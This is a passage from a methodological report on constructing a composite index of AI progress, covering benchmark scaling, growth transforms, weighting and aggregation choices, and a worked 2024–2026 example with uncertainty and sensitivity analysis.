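*p* = 1 / [1 + e^(−*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))]

Here *t* is the time the task takes a skilled human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is a slope. This is the ECI formula with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty. Epoch AI plots capability itself, while METR's headline figure is *h* rather than log *h*.

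Lewis finds that a model's time horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points of METR's tasks it completes. A model that went from 50% to 80% would therefore gain five doublings, a 32-fold increase. He suggests this is because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to hours, that gain of 426 minutes would make one version update a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress put together, which would be strange. Lewis takes seriously the argument that hours measure economic value, since employers pay for labour by the hour, but points out that completing eight-hour test tasks is not the same as doing a day's work.

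### What order alone can show

A builder who trusts only the order of the models cannot support any claim about the pace of a single rising series, because relabeling the scale can turn the series into a straight line without changing the order. This applies to "progress has doubled", "progress is slowing", and any target that compares two slopes of the ECI.

Conclusions about dates are the same on any scale that keeps the models in order, because calendar time does have equal steps. If open-weight models reach the level of an earlier frontier model eight months after its release, the gap is eight months on every such scale. Comparisons of speed over the same range of capability are also unaffected. If one developer took a year to get from the level of GPT-4 to that of o3, and another later took six months, the second was faster over that range, although it may have been able to copy the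 first. Estimates of algorithmic progress don't depend on the scale either, because they compare the compute needed to reach one fixed level.

Ranking models by capability and counting the ranks would still not measure the pace of progress because, as Lewis points out, a developer could make the frontier's rank rise much faster by releasing a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one.

Relying only on the order of scores is too strict, though. Lewis accepts that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in some absurd transformation of it, such as its 250th power. A builder can therefore ask how distorted the scale would have to be to show an acceleration when the real pace hadn't changed. To produce an apparent doubling of pace, each point above the turning point would have to represent half as much real progress as each point below it. A slight distortion could produce a 10%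 increase, so an increase that small should be treated as very weak evidence of acceleration. This is another reason to set a high threshold for the target.

### Time horizons as a scale

Time horizons have an advantage over the ECI because they are measured in units of time, which have meaning outside the test. The statistical evidence supports using them to measure growth, but only over part of the range.

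Difficulty rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except in the flat stretch that Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found between 2 and 30 minutes. Their method, which does not assume a straight line, predicted unseen results better than the standard method on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement was for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

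They also estimated an ability score for each model, and it matched METR's log time horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). The log time horizon is therefore a good summary of ability on these tasks, even where converting it to minutes is misleading. This doesn't answer Lewis's objection, because the ability scores also depend on a logistic curve. The relationship also may not stay linear for tasks longer than those in the set, and it can be much weaker in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time was a poor predictor of AI success at understanding videos.

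The level of a time horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 adds a constant to its logarithm, which doesn't change the growth rate. The shift would still move the date at which AI passes a fixed horizon by about five months at the current pace. Growth would also be underestimated if METR gave its harder tasks to faster people, because the long tasks would look shorter than they are.

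The choice of curve matters most for the best models, since few tasks are long enough to test them. METR found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, so an index should not react to a single model's horizon. In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved, because the fitted curve became steeper.

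Even on a logarithmic scale, it is hard to tell steady growth from an acceleration. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the data available in February 2026, and all four fitted equally well. The steady exponential curve reached a one-month time horizon in September 2028, and an accelerating curve reached it in November 2027. Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports about 3.6 months for METR's November update, but Kinniment and colleagues had also added new tasks, so the difference is weak evidence that progress sped up.

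### A transform for each indicator

The table gives a suitable measure of growth for each indicator. Adoption and productivity appear for use in a separate index of economic growth.

| Family | Indicator | Measure of growth | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chip sales, capital spending | Change in the logarithm | True zero, and growth in proportion to size |
| Economy | Developers' revenue | Change in the logarithm, company by company | Shifts in market share would distort the total |
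| Economy | Share of firms using AI | Change in the log-odds | A share cannot exceed 100% |
| Economy | Productivity growth | Simple difference | Already a growth rate |
| Research | Code output, surveys of value | Change in the logarithm | Both are multiples of an earlier level |
| Research | Average automation rating | Simple difference | A rating of 4 is not twice a rating of 2 |
| Capability | ECI | Difference in points, within one edition | The zero is arbitrary |
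| Capability | Time horizon | Change in the logarithm | Constant errors in human times cancel |

The log-odds of a share *p* are log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. They turn the usual S-shaped adoption curve of a new technology into a straight line, so adoption does not seem to accelerate merely because it has reached the steep part of the curve. For the automation rating and the ECI, where it is most doubtful that equal steps represent equal progress, the builder should also publish the dates when each series passed fixed levels.

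These growth figures still have different units, so the last step is a z-score with frozen values:

*z*(*t*) = [*g*(*t*) − *m*₀] / *s*₀

Here *g*(*t*) is the measure of growth from the table, and *m*₀ and *s*₀ are its mean and standard deviation in the base period. A steady pace gives a value near zero, and a lasting acceleration gives a lasting positive value. Dividing each growth rate by its own earlier average would be easier to read, but it fails for any series that used to be nearly flat.

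The natural base period is the one in the target's dating rule, March 2024 to October 2025. It contains only six full quarters, so *s*₀ would be uncertain by about a third for a quarterly series. Anthropic's automation ratings start in February 2026, after that period ends. Their scale can't be set until a year of monthly figures exists, and it will then be based on a period in which research may already have sped up.

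## Weighting the indicators and adding them up

Once every indicator has a z-score, the builder multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights determine, for example, how much chip sales must speed up to offset a slowdown in research productivity.

### Equal weights and expert judgement

Most composite indicators use equal weights, according to the OECD. Equal weighting needs no data on the target and leaves the builder little room to adjust the weights until the index looks right. It can also work well. In 1990, an equally weighted version of the experimental recession index did about as well as the full model.

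Equal weights can hide the fact that nobody knows which indicators matter most. They also make the result depend on how many indicators each family has. With three compute series and one research series, compute gets 75% of the weight. The builder can avoid this by giving each family the same weight and dividing it equally among the family's indicators.

The alternative is to ask experts. In the budget allocation method, each expert distributes a fixed number of points, such as 100, among the indicators. The OECD recommends this for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because longer lists overtax the experts. Experts can consider things that a short data series can't show, such as how long new chips take to speed up research. But they may all make the same mistake, and averaging their answers won't correct it.

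Stanford's country tool uses weights chosen by judgement. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* has 42 indicators in eight groups, far above the OECD's limit. Grouping helps because an expert can weight the eight groups first and then the indicators in each, about five on average. The AI Index team consulted a panel of experts on the default weights, which users can change. Stanford HAI's *Global Vibrancy Tool* page describes the defaults as the team's assessment of relative importance.

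Responsible AI is an exception. The team gave it a lower weight because they had few indicators for it, so its weight reflects the quality of the data as well as the importance of the subject. The OECD warns that weighting by data quality favours whatever is easy to measure. In an index of research speed, it would favour chip sales over the work inside companies. Weights should also be reviewed whenever the indicators change, as they did when Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues streamlined the set in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025).

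### Principal components and regression

Principal components analysis takes the weights from the indicators' own history. It chooses the weights *w* that make the variance of the composite as large as possible, on the condition that their squares add up to one:

maximise Var[Σ *w*(*q*) × *z*(*q*, *t*)], with Σ *w*(*q*)² = 1

Principal component analysis chooses the weights that give the index the largest variance, which favours indicators that move together. Suppose an index has three standardised indicators. Capital spending and chip sales have a correlation of 0.7, and research productivity is uncorrelated with either. The method gives the two compute series weights of 0.71 each and research productivity a weight of zero, so the index measures only compute.

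Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, argues that weighting indicators by their correlations makes sense only if they are all proxies for the same hidden quantity. The method is especially risky for a leading index, because an indicator that turns six months before the others will correlate less with their current values and may get a low weight for being early.

Regression uses the target itself. If *y* is the pace of research and *h* is the intended lead time, the builder estimates

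*y*(*t* + *h*) = *b*₀ + Σ *b*(*q*) × *z*(*q*, *t*) + *e*(*t* + *h*)

and uses the coefficients *b*(*q*) as weights. The last term, *e*, is the forecasting error. Ravallion suggests something similar for the World Bank's index of how easy it is to do business. If the purpose of that index is to identify rules that hold back growth, a regression of growth on its components could guide the weights.

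There are too few observations for AI. An equation with five indicators and a constant has six coefficients, and the base period has six full quarters. Such an equation will normally fit the six quarters perfectly, even if the indicators are random numbers, so the fit is no evidence that it could predict the seventh.

### The dynamic factor model

Stock and Watson (1989), in *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators*, assumed that several economic series move together because they all reflect one hidden variable, the state of the economy. Let *x*(*q*, *t*) be the logarithm of series *q*, let *c*(*t*) be the hidden variable, and let Δ mean the change since the previous month. A simple version of the model is

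Δ*x*(*q*, *t*) = *β*(*q*) + *γ*(*q*) × Δ*c*(*t*) + *u*(*q*, *t*)

*u*(*q*, *t*) = *d*(*q*) × *u*(*q*, *t* − 1) + *ε*(*q*, *t*)

Δ*c*(*t*) = *δ* + *φ* × Δ*c*(*t* − 1) + *η*(*t*)

The top equation splits the change in each series into a constant *β*, a response *γ* to the hidden variable, and a remainder *u* specific to that series. The other two equations let the remainder and the hidden variable carry over from one month to the next, with random shocks *ε* and *η*. The full model allows longer delays.

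The method relies on the remainders being unrelated to each other and to the hidden variable, so any movement that the series share must come from *c*. A computer finds the coefficients that make the observed data most likely. It then estimates *c* with a Kalman filter, which predicts each month's figures, compares them with the actual ones and corrects its estimate of *c*. Noisy series lead to smaller corrections. In the simplest case, where two series respond equally to *c* but one has a remainder twice as large, the noisier series gets a quarter of the other's weight.

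This produces a coincident index. To get a leading index from it, Stock and Watson regressed the growth of *c* on its own past values and on their leading indicators. That step also needs a long record.

Stock and Watson warn against treating the hidden factor as the single cause of everything the series have in common. Several different shocks could produce the same factor, as long as each moves the series in roughly the same proportions. For AI, chip sales, revenue and job postings might rise together because research is speeding up or because investors are enthusiastic. The model can't separate these explanations, so a builder who labelled the factor "AI progress" would be guessing.

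The extra complexity may also make little difference to the index. Stock and Watson's coincident index was numerically similar to the official one, which used a much simpler method. Orr, Rich and Rosen (1999), in *Two New Indexes Offer a Broad View of Economic Activity*, calculated an index by each method for New York and New Jersey. Someone building an AI index could do the same once there is enough data. With five indicators, even the simple version of the model has about 20 coefficients to estimate, and six quarters of data give only 30 observations. Stock and Watson had about thirty years of monthly data on four series.

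| Method | What it needs | How it fails | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | A sensible grouping of indicators | Ignores real differences in importance | Yes |
| Expert points | A well-informed panel and a short list | Experts can share the same mistake | Yes |
| Principal components | A long history of the indicators | Favours duplicates over early or unusual indicators | No |
| Regression | Many past changes in the target | Fits chance patterns | No |
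| Dynamic factor model | A long history of several related series | Treats any shared movement as the hidden factor | No |

When the target has barely occurred, the practical choice is between equal weights and expert judgement. For a first index, the builder should weight compute and research equally, divide each half equally among its indicators, and depart from this only for a reason written down in advance.

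Two sets of weights can give very similar indices and still lead to different decisions. Ravallion compared two versions of a World Bank index of countries' policies, one with equal weights and one that emphasised governance, and found a correlation of 0.96. Yet the Bank's aid formula is so sensitive to the index that the choice of weights changed the estimated aid of 31 out of 77 countries by at least 20%. An AI index could have the same problem if a law required audits when the index was above a certain level.

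### Stated weights and real influence

A weight of 20% doesn't mean that an indicator accounts for 20% of the movement in the index. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure an indicator's real influence by its main effect:

*S*(*q*) = Var[E(CI | *z*(*q*))] / Var(CI)

E(CI | *z*(*q*)) is the average value of the index for a given value of the indicator. The main effect is the fraction of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if the indicator were held fixed. When the relationship between the indicator and the index is linear, the main effect equals their squared correlation.

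In one example, a university dean gives equal weights to publications, teaching and administration. If the three scores are unrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others have a variance of 1, the main effects are 0.78 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others, so publications have 49 times the influence of teaching despite the equal weights.

Z-scores remove this problem at first, but it can return if the index's standard deviations are frozen, because an indicator that becomes more volatile after the base period gains influence.

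Z-scores don't remove the effect of correlation. If all three scores have the same variance and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the main effects are 0.66 for teaching, 0.66 for administration, and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

Real rankings have the same problem. In the Times Higher Education Supplement's 2008 university ranking, Paruolo and colleagues found that the recruiters' review had a weight of 10% and a main effect of 0.54, while the teacher/student ratio had a weight of 20% and a main effect of 0.20.

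The builder can try to work backwards from the desired influence to the weights. In the dean's second case, weights of 46% for publications and 27% for each of the others would give all three the same influence. But sometimes no sensible weights exist. If one indicator has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two others, which are uncorrelated with each other, equal influence would require weights of −33%, 67% and 67%, so a rise in the first indicator would lower the index.

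It is too early to make this kind of correction with AI data. A correlation of 0.7 measured over six quarters is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to almost 1. The builder should publish the main effects beside the stated weights, but wait for a longer record before tuning the weights to them.

### Counting the same change twice

Correlation is most misleading when several indicators record the same event. Suppose customers pay an AI developer an extra $10 billion. The developer spends $7 billion of it renting compute, and the cloud company spends $5 billion of that on chips. Revenue, capital spending and chip sales all rise because of one change in demand.

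If an index gives equal weights to these three series and a survey of research productivity, it rises by 0.75 when all three series rise by one standard deviation and the survey doesn't move. If the builder instead puts the three series in one group and the survey in another, and weights the two groups equally, the index rises by 0.5.

Dropping the duplicates is another option, but a high correlation doesn't always justify it. The OECD gives the example of an e-business index in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The two could still measure different aspects of adoption. Keeping related series in one group also lets their errors partly cancel. For instance, a delayed shipment affects chip sales but may not affect capital spending.

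### Averages and bottlenecks

A weighted sum lets a high score on one indicator compensate for a low score on another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, allows less compensation. For scores of 9 and 1,

arithmetic mean = (9 + 1) / 2 = 5

geometric mean = √(9 × 1) = 3

If two equally weighted indicators score 9 and 1, raising either score by one point lifts the arithmetic mean to 5.5. The geometric mean rises to only 3.2 if the 9 becomes 10, but to 4.2 if the 1 becomes 2, so it rises more when the weaker score improves.

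Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places both on one scale, the generalised mean:

*M*(*p*) = [(1/*n*) × Σ *x*(*q*)^*p*]^(1/*p*)

The power mean with exponent *p* is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. For scores of 9 and 1, the harmonic mean is 1.8. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

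The right way to combine the indicators depends on what they represent. If they all measure the same thing, an arithmetic mean suits them because it averages out their errors. If they are inputs that progress requires, a high average can hide a bottleneck. For example, an AI laboratory with twice as many chips but no extra electricity can't run twice as many experiments.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an average can hide. It compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, each worth 10% of the total.

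| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but neither model could store new long-term memories. A model could score a total of 90 and still have this defect. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to amnesia and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. They add that developers work around the defect by giving models very long working memories, which takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last for weeks.

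In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed would earn 9 points towards general intelligence even if it remembered nothing. Changing the weights wouldn't fully solve this, because any weighted sum lets other abilities make up for a missing one.

A geometric mean has the opposite problem. A single zero makes the whole result zero, so GPT-5 would score the same as a system with no abilities. Fourati gets 16 for GPT-5 only by replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks, and replacing it with 1% would give 39. Without such replacements, a new model that improved from 0% to 1% on memory storage and changed in no other way would raise the geometric mean from 0 to 39. An index of AI progress would then show a huge acceleration.

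Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1, which gives 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5. This reduces the effect of a zero, but the range of *p* is a judgement, as are the weights.

Geometric means can also imply strange trade-offs. The United Nations adopted one for its Human Development Index in 2010, partly so that a high score on income, education or health could no longer fully make up for a low score on another. Ravallion calculated that, under the new index, an extra year of life was worth about 50 cents of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's income score was so low that life expectancy there would have had to exceed 150 years for its overall score to match the next-lowest country's.

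An index built from z-scores can't use a geometric mean because some of the scores are negative. Using logarithms doesn't prevent compensation. Averaging logarithmic growth rates gives the logarithmic growth rate of the geometric mean of the levels, so fast growth in one input still offsets slow growth in another. If the supply of chips quadruples and the supply of electricity doesn't change, this average shows a doubling.

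Taking the lowest score would catch the bottleneck but ignore everything else. It would also understate progress if researchers can work around a shortage, for instance with methods that need less compute. Nobody yet knows how far the inputs to AI research can replace each other. The builder should therefore use the arithmetic mean and publish the lowest family score next to it. If compute stands at +3 and research at −1, the index is +1, and readers can see from the −1 that research is still slower than before.

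### One number or a dashboard

Ravallion calls a composite index a "mashup index" when theory and practice give little guidance on its design, so its producer can choose almost everything. Unlike GDP, an index of AI progress fits this description.

His main complaint is that such indices hide their trade-offs. Suppose chip sales and research productivity have equal weights, and their growth rates have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1 doublings a year. A speed-up of 0.3 doublings a year in chip sales then cancels a slowdown of 0.1 in research productivity. A reader who sees only "50% each" can't know this, so the builder should state the trade-off in the original units.

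Ravallion also doubts that a composite is much use for making decisions. A government that wants to reduce poverty has to know whether a region lacks income or services, and an index that combines the two hides the answer. Similarly, someone following AI needs to know whether chips or good research ideas are in short supply, because the two shortages call for different responses. On this view, a dashboard that shows each indicator separately is more informative. Ravallion would still keep composite indices, but he wants their producers to claim less for them.

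The usual reply is that readers will combine the indicators anyway. Someone who looks at six charts and concludes that AI is speeding up has given each chart a weight, perhaps based on how striking it was. Nobody else can check those weights, and they may change from month to month. Ravallion acknowledges that the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi saw explicit weights as an advantage of composite indices.

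This reply is persuasive for a leading index, because counting its successes and false alarms requires a fixed rule. A dashboard without such a rule can't be tested this way. But the builder can publish both an index and a dashboard. Readers could even try their own weights on a website, as the OECD's Better Life Index allows, if one official set stays fixed for judging the predictions.

### The diffusion index

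A diffusion index, like the one in the Conference Board's recession rule, is a middle course between a single average and a dashboard. Most AI series nearly always rise, so an AI version should count the indicators that are speeding up, not those that are rising:

*D*(*t*) = 100 × [number speeding up + ½ × number with no clear change] / *n*

An indicator is speeding up if it grew faster over the latest six months than over the six months before. The builder should set a minimum difference between the two growth rates for each indicator in advance, and count anything smaller as no clear change.

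One extreme indicator can't dominate a diffusion index. Suppose the growth rates of six indicators change by +6.0, +0.2, −0.2, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.4 standard deviations. The average change is +0.83, which looks like a broad acceleration. If all six changes exceed their minimum differences, the diffusion index is only 33, because just two of the six indicators have sped up.

The diffusion index also doesn't need a standard deviation to put the indicators on a common scale, so an unusual base period matters less. But it still depends on whether the builder uses logarithms.

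However, this measure ignores the size of a change once it passes the minimum. It is also coarse with few indicators, and chance can produce high readings. If six independent indicators each have an even chance of speeding up, at least five will do so 11% of the time. The chance that all six will speed up is one in 64, but it rises to one in eight if they are really three pairs of near-duplicates. The builder should therefore count each set of near-duplicates as one indicator here too.

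An AI index could combine two measures, as the Conference Board's rule does, and signal only when its average is high and more than half of its indicators are speeding up.

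## A worked index and how far it depends on its builder's choices

A very small index is enough to test how much the scaling and the weights matter. The one below uses real figures for 2024, 2025 and 2026. It is only an illustration, because it covers just three years, the last year is unfinished, and one of its four series begins in March 2026.

### The figures

The index starts with the yearly gain in the frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the record was 126.19 at the end of 2023 (GPT-4), 142.67 at the end of 2024 (o1), 155.07 at the end of 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 162.48 on 1 September (Claude Fable 5). The gains are

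2024: 142.67 − 126.19 = 16.48

2025: 155.07 − 142.67 = 12.40

2026: (162.48 − 155.07) × 12/8 = 11.12

The last line scales eight months up to a full year. The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, but Epoch AI considers relative changes in its slope meaningful, so a builder can divide one year's gain by another's.

Developers disclose too little about their largest training runs for anyone to calculate a separate growth rate for each year. Globaia's *The Acceleration* reports only a trend of about fivefold growth a year since 2020. The index therefore assumes log₂ 5 = 2.32 doublings in each of the three years.

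Todd's growth rates for frontier developers' revenue convert to 1.68 doublings in 2024 (log₂ 3.2), 2.23 in 2025 (log₂ 4.7) and 3.00 a year in early 2026 (log₂ 8).

The remaining series is the share of research tasks at Anthropic that AI leads. According to Globaia, the published shares from March to August 2026 were 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26%. The series has no values for 2024 or 2025, so the calculation begins without it.

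The table shows the other three series as ratios and z-scores. The ratio divides each year's pace by the 2024 pace. The z-score uses the mean and standard deviation of the same three years, because there is no earlier base period. The standard deviation is 2.29 points for the ECI and 0.54 doublings for revenue.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier ECI, points a year | 16.48 | 12.40 | 11.12 |
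| Ratio | 1 | 0.752 | 0.674 |
| z-score | 1.377 | −0.407 | −0.969 |
| Largest training run, doublings a year | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z-score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developers' revenue, doublings a year | 1.68 | 2.23 | 3.00 |
| Ratio | 1 | 1.330 | 1.788 |
| z-score | −1.154 | −0.131 | 1.285 |

The compute series never changes, so its standard deviation is zero and its z-score would be zero divided by zero. The table lists the z-score as 0, meaning no deviation from the average.

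### Six versions

One set of weights treats the three series equally. The other counts the ECI twice, giving it 50% and the others 25% each. There is a reasonable case for this, because the ECI is the only direct measure of capability here, and revenue and compute partly overlap. For 2026, the four versions based on ratios are

arithmetic mean, equal weights: (0.674 + 1 + 1.788) / 3 = 1.15

arithmetic mean, ECI doubled: 0.5 × 0.674 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.788 = 1.03

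geometric mean, equal weights: (0.674 × 1 × 1.788)^(1/3) = 1.06

geometric mean, ECI doubled: 0.674^0.5 × 1^0.25 × 1.788^0.25 = 0.95

For 2025, the same formulas with 0.752, 1 and 1.330 give 1.03, 0.96, 1.00 and 0.93.

The two z-score versions for 2026 are

equal weights: (−0.969 + 0 + 1.285) / 3 = 0.11

ECI doubled: 0.5 × (−0.969) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1.285 = −0.16

The negative scores rule out geometric means. *COIN Tool* (Saisana, Becker and colleagues, 2017), a guide to a spreadsheet for building composite indicators, suggests adding a constant such as 5 to every z-score to make them all positive. The geometric mean would then depend on the constant, which is one more arbitrary choice for the builder.

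| Version | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, arithmetic, equal weights | 1 | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| Ratio, arithmetic, ECI doubled | 1 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Ratio, geometric, equal weights | 1 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Ratio, geometric, ECI doubled | 1 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| z-score, equal weights | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.11 |
| z-score, ECI doubled | 0.40 | −0.24 | −0.16 |

In all six versions, 2026 was faster than 2025. It was also faster than 2024 in four versions and slower in two. Compared with 2024, 2025 was slower in four versions, level in one and faster in one.

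### Assumptions that all six versions share

The agreement about 2026 and 2025 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all six versions use the same inputs. If the largest training run had only doubled in 2026, instead of growing five-fold, all six would put 2026 behind 2025. This is quite possible, since no developer has announced a run twice the size of Grok 4's. In the version with a geometric mean and the ECI doubled, even 4.4-fold growth would reverse the order.

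The date on which each year ends matters just as much. OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024. If the builder ended each year on 15 December, o1 would count towards 2025, and the record at the end of the 2024 period would be o1-mini's 136.64. The ECI gain would then be 10.45 points in 2024 and 18.43 in 2025, and 2026 would again rank behind 2025 in all six versions.

A builder could also measure the pace between the record-setting releases, and divide each gain by the time that actually passed:

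GPT-4 to o1: 16.48 points in 644 days, or 9.3 a year

o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro: 12.40 points in 359 days, or 12.6 a year

GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5: 7.41 points in 180 days, or 15.0 a year

The calendar-year figures fall from 16.5 to 11.1, while the release-to-release figures rise from 9.3 to 15.0, although both come from the same four scores. They differ mainly because GPT-4 set its record in March 2023. The calendar-year method counts the whole gain from GPT-4 to o1 in 2024, while the release-to-release method spreads it over 21 months. With the release-to-release figures, all six versions show progress speeding up every year.

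Later data could change the result again, but the builder would have to recalculate every year's gain from Globaia's November edition before drawing any conclusion. That edition puts the frontier at 174. Subtracting the September edition's score for GPT-5.2 Pro gives a gain of about 19 points in eleven months, or 21 a year, which would make 2026 the fastest year in all six versions. But this mixes two editions, and GPT-4's score is about four points lower in the November one.

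### Leaving out the incomplete series or filling it in

Leaving out the automation series implicitly assigns it a value. If three series average 1.15, adding a fourth at 1.15 leaves the average unchanged, so omitting the series gives the same result as assuming that automation sped up exactly as much as the average of the others. Saisana and colleagues call this "shadow imputation".

The alternative is to estimate the missing values. How safe this is depends on why they are missing, and the OECD distinguishes three cases. Values may be missing completely at random, as when a computer fault deletes a few months. They may be missing for a reason that can be seen in other data, which can then help to fill the gap. Or the reason may be the values themselves, as when people with high incomes decline to report them. No statistical test can identify the last case, and most methods of filling gaps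 assume that it doesn't apply.

It probably applies here. A company has little reason to publish a measure of AI-led research while AI leads almost none of it, so the missing values are likely to be lower than the published ones. The series also has values for only 6 of the 32 months from January 2024 to August 2026.

To fill it, the builder can measure growth in log-odds by counting how many times the odds double. Between March and August 2026, the odds rose from 0.01/0.99 to 0.26/0.74. That is 5.12 doublings in five months, or 12.3 a year.

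Suppose AI led 0.1% of the work at the start of 2024, and the odds then grew at a steady rate until the share reached 1% in March 2026. This makes 3.34 doublings in 26 months, or 1.54 a year. The ratio for 2026 is then 12.3/1.54 = 8.0, and the ratio for 2025 is 1. With the fourth series included, equal weights are 25% each, and doubling the ECI gives it 40% and the others 20%. The ratio versions for 2026 become

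arithmetic mean, equal weights: (0.674 + 1 + 1.788 + 8.0) / 4 = 2.86

arithmetic mean, ECI doubled: 0.4 × 0.674 + 0.2 × (1 + 1.788 + 8.0) = 2.42

geometric mean, equal weights: (0.674 × 1 × 1.788 × 8.0)^(1/4) = 1.76

geometric mean, ECI doubled: 0.674^0.4 × (1 × 1.788 × 8.0)^0.2 = 1.45

| Version, with the automation series filled in | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, arithmetic, equal weights | 1 | 1.02 | 2.86 |
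| Ratio, arithmetic, ECI doubled | 1 | 0.97 | 2.42 |
| Ratio, geometric, equal weights | 1 | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Ratio, geometric, ECI doubled | 1 | 0.94 | 1.45 |
| z-score, equal weights | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0.43 |
| z-score, ECI doubled | 0.18 | −0.33 | 0.15 |

Five of the six versions now make 2026 the fastest year, and in one of them progress is nearly three times as fast as in 2024. That result comes almost entirely from the guess that the starting share is 0.1%. A starting share of 0.01% would give a ratio of 4 instead of 8, and a starting share of 0.5% would give 26. The version with an arithmetic mean and equal weights would then be 1.9 or 7.5, respectively.

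The z-scores hide this problem because they are −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 for any guess that gives 2024 and 2025 the same pace and 2026 a faster one. The result looks stable even though the builder guessed two of the three values.

The 2026 figure is also uncertain because a share that rounds to 1% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which puts the annual pace between 10.9 and 14.7 doublings. Most of the growth came before May. From May to August, the share rose from 12% to 26%, a pace of only 5.5 doublings a year.

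The OECD warns that filling a gap with a single value makes the data look more certain than they are. It prefers multiple imputation, in which the builder fills the gap many times with different plausible values and calculates the index each time. Here the results would vary too widely to be of much use. It is better to leave the series out of the index, chart it separately, and add it from a date announced in advance, once it has its own base period.

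### Uncertainty analysis

The six versions vary only the scaling, the weights and the type of mean. An uncertainty analysis varies everything in doubt at the same time, including the data. The OECD handbook describes it in three steps:

1. List every uncertain choice and every uncertain figure, and give each a probability distribution. For a choice between two kinds of mean, this could be a coin toss. For an ECI score, it would be a curve that matches the published error range.
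2. Draw one value at random for each item on the list and calculate the index. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. Examine the spread of the results, for example the range that contains the middle 90% of them.

Saisana and colleagues recommend varying the weights by drawing each one at random from a chosen range, then dividing each by their sum so that they add up to one. They suggest about a thousand draws. The handbook's example instead picks one of 20 experts at random for each draw and uses that expert's weights.

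The ECI's error ranges are wide enough to affect the index. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and 140.9 to 143.7 for o1. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal, the 90% interval for the 2024 gain is about 11.6 to 21.3 points. With an arithmetic mean and equal weights, ECI errors alone would give a range of about 1.0 to 1.3 for the 2026 result.

The builder should draw the scores rather than the gains, because an error in one score can affect the gains for two years. If o1's true score is two points lower, the gain for 2024 shrinks by two points and the gain for 2025 grows by two. Revisions are another source of error. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1 in the September data.

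Errors in the ratings add to the uncertainty in the automation series. Globaia reports that Claude's ratings matched those of Anthropic's staff exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time, whereas two staff members gave the same task the same rating only 35% of the time. Random disagreements largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks, but a tendency to rate AI's contribution too high would not.

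The results also need a common unit, because a ratio of 1.15 and a z-score of 0.11 cannot go into the same average. The handbook uses each country's rank. An index of progress could use each year's rank, or just whether 2026 came out ahead of 2024.

In the handbook's test of the Technology Achievement Index, countries moved almost three places on average from their original ranks. The Netherlands originally ranked 6th, but its typical rank varied from 6th to 16th depending on the combination of weighting and aggregation methods. The OECD concluded that a robust index is highly unlikely if its builders disagree about how to aggregate.

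### Sensitivity analysis

Uncertainty analysis measures how far the results spread, and sensitivity analysis finds out which choices are responsible. It divides the variance of the results among the choices, using two numbers for each. The first-order index is the same formula as an indicator's main effect, with a choice *X*(*i*) in place of the indicator and the result *Y* in place of the composite:

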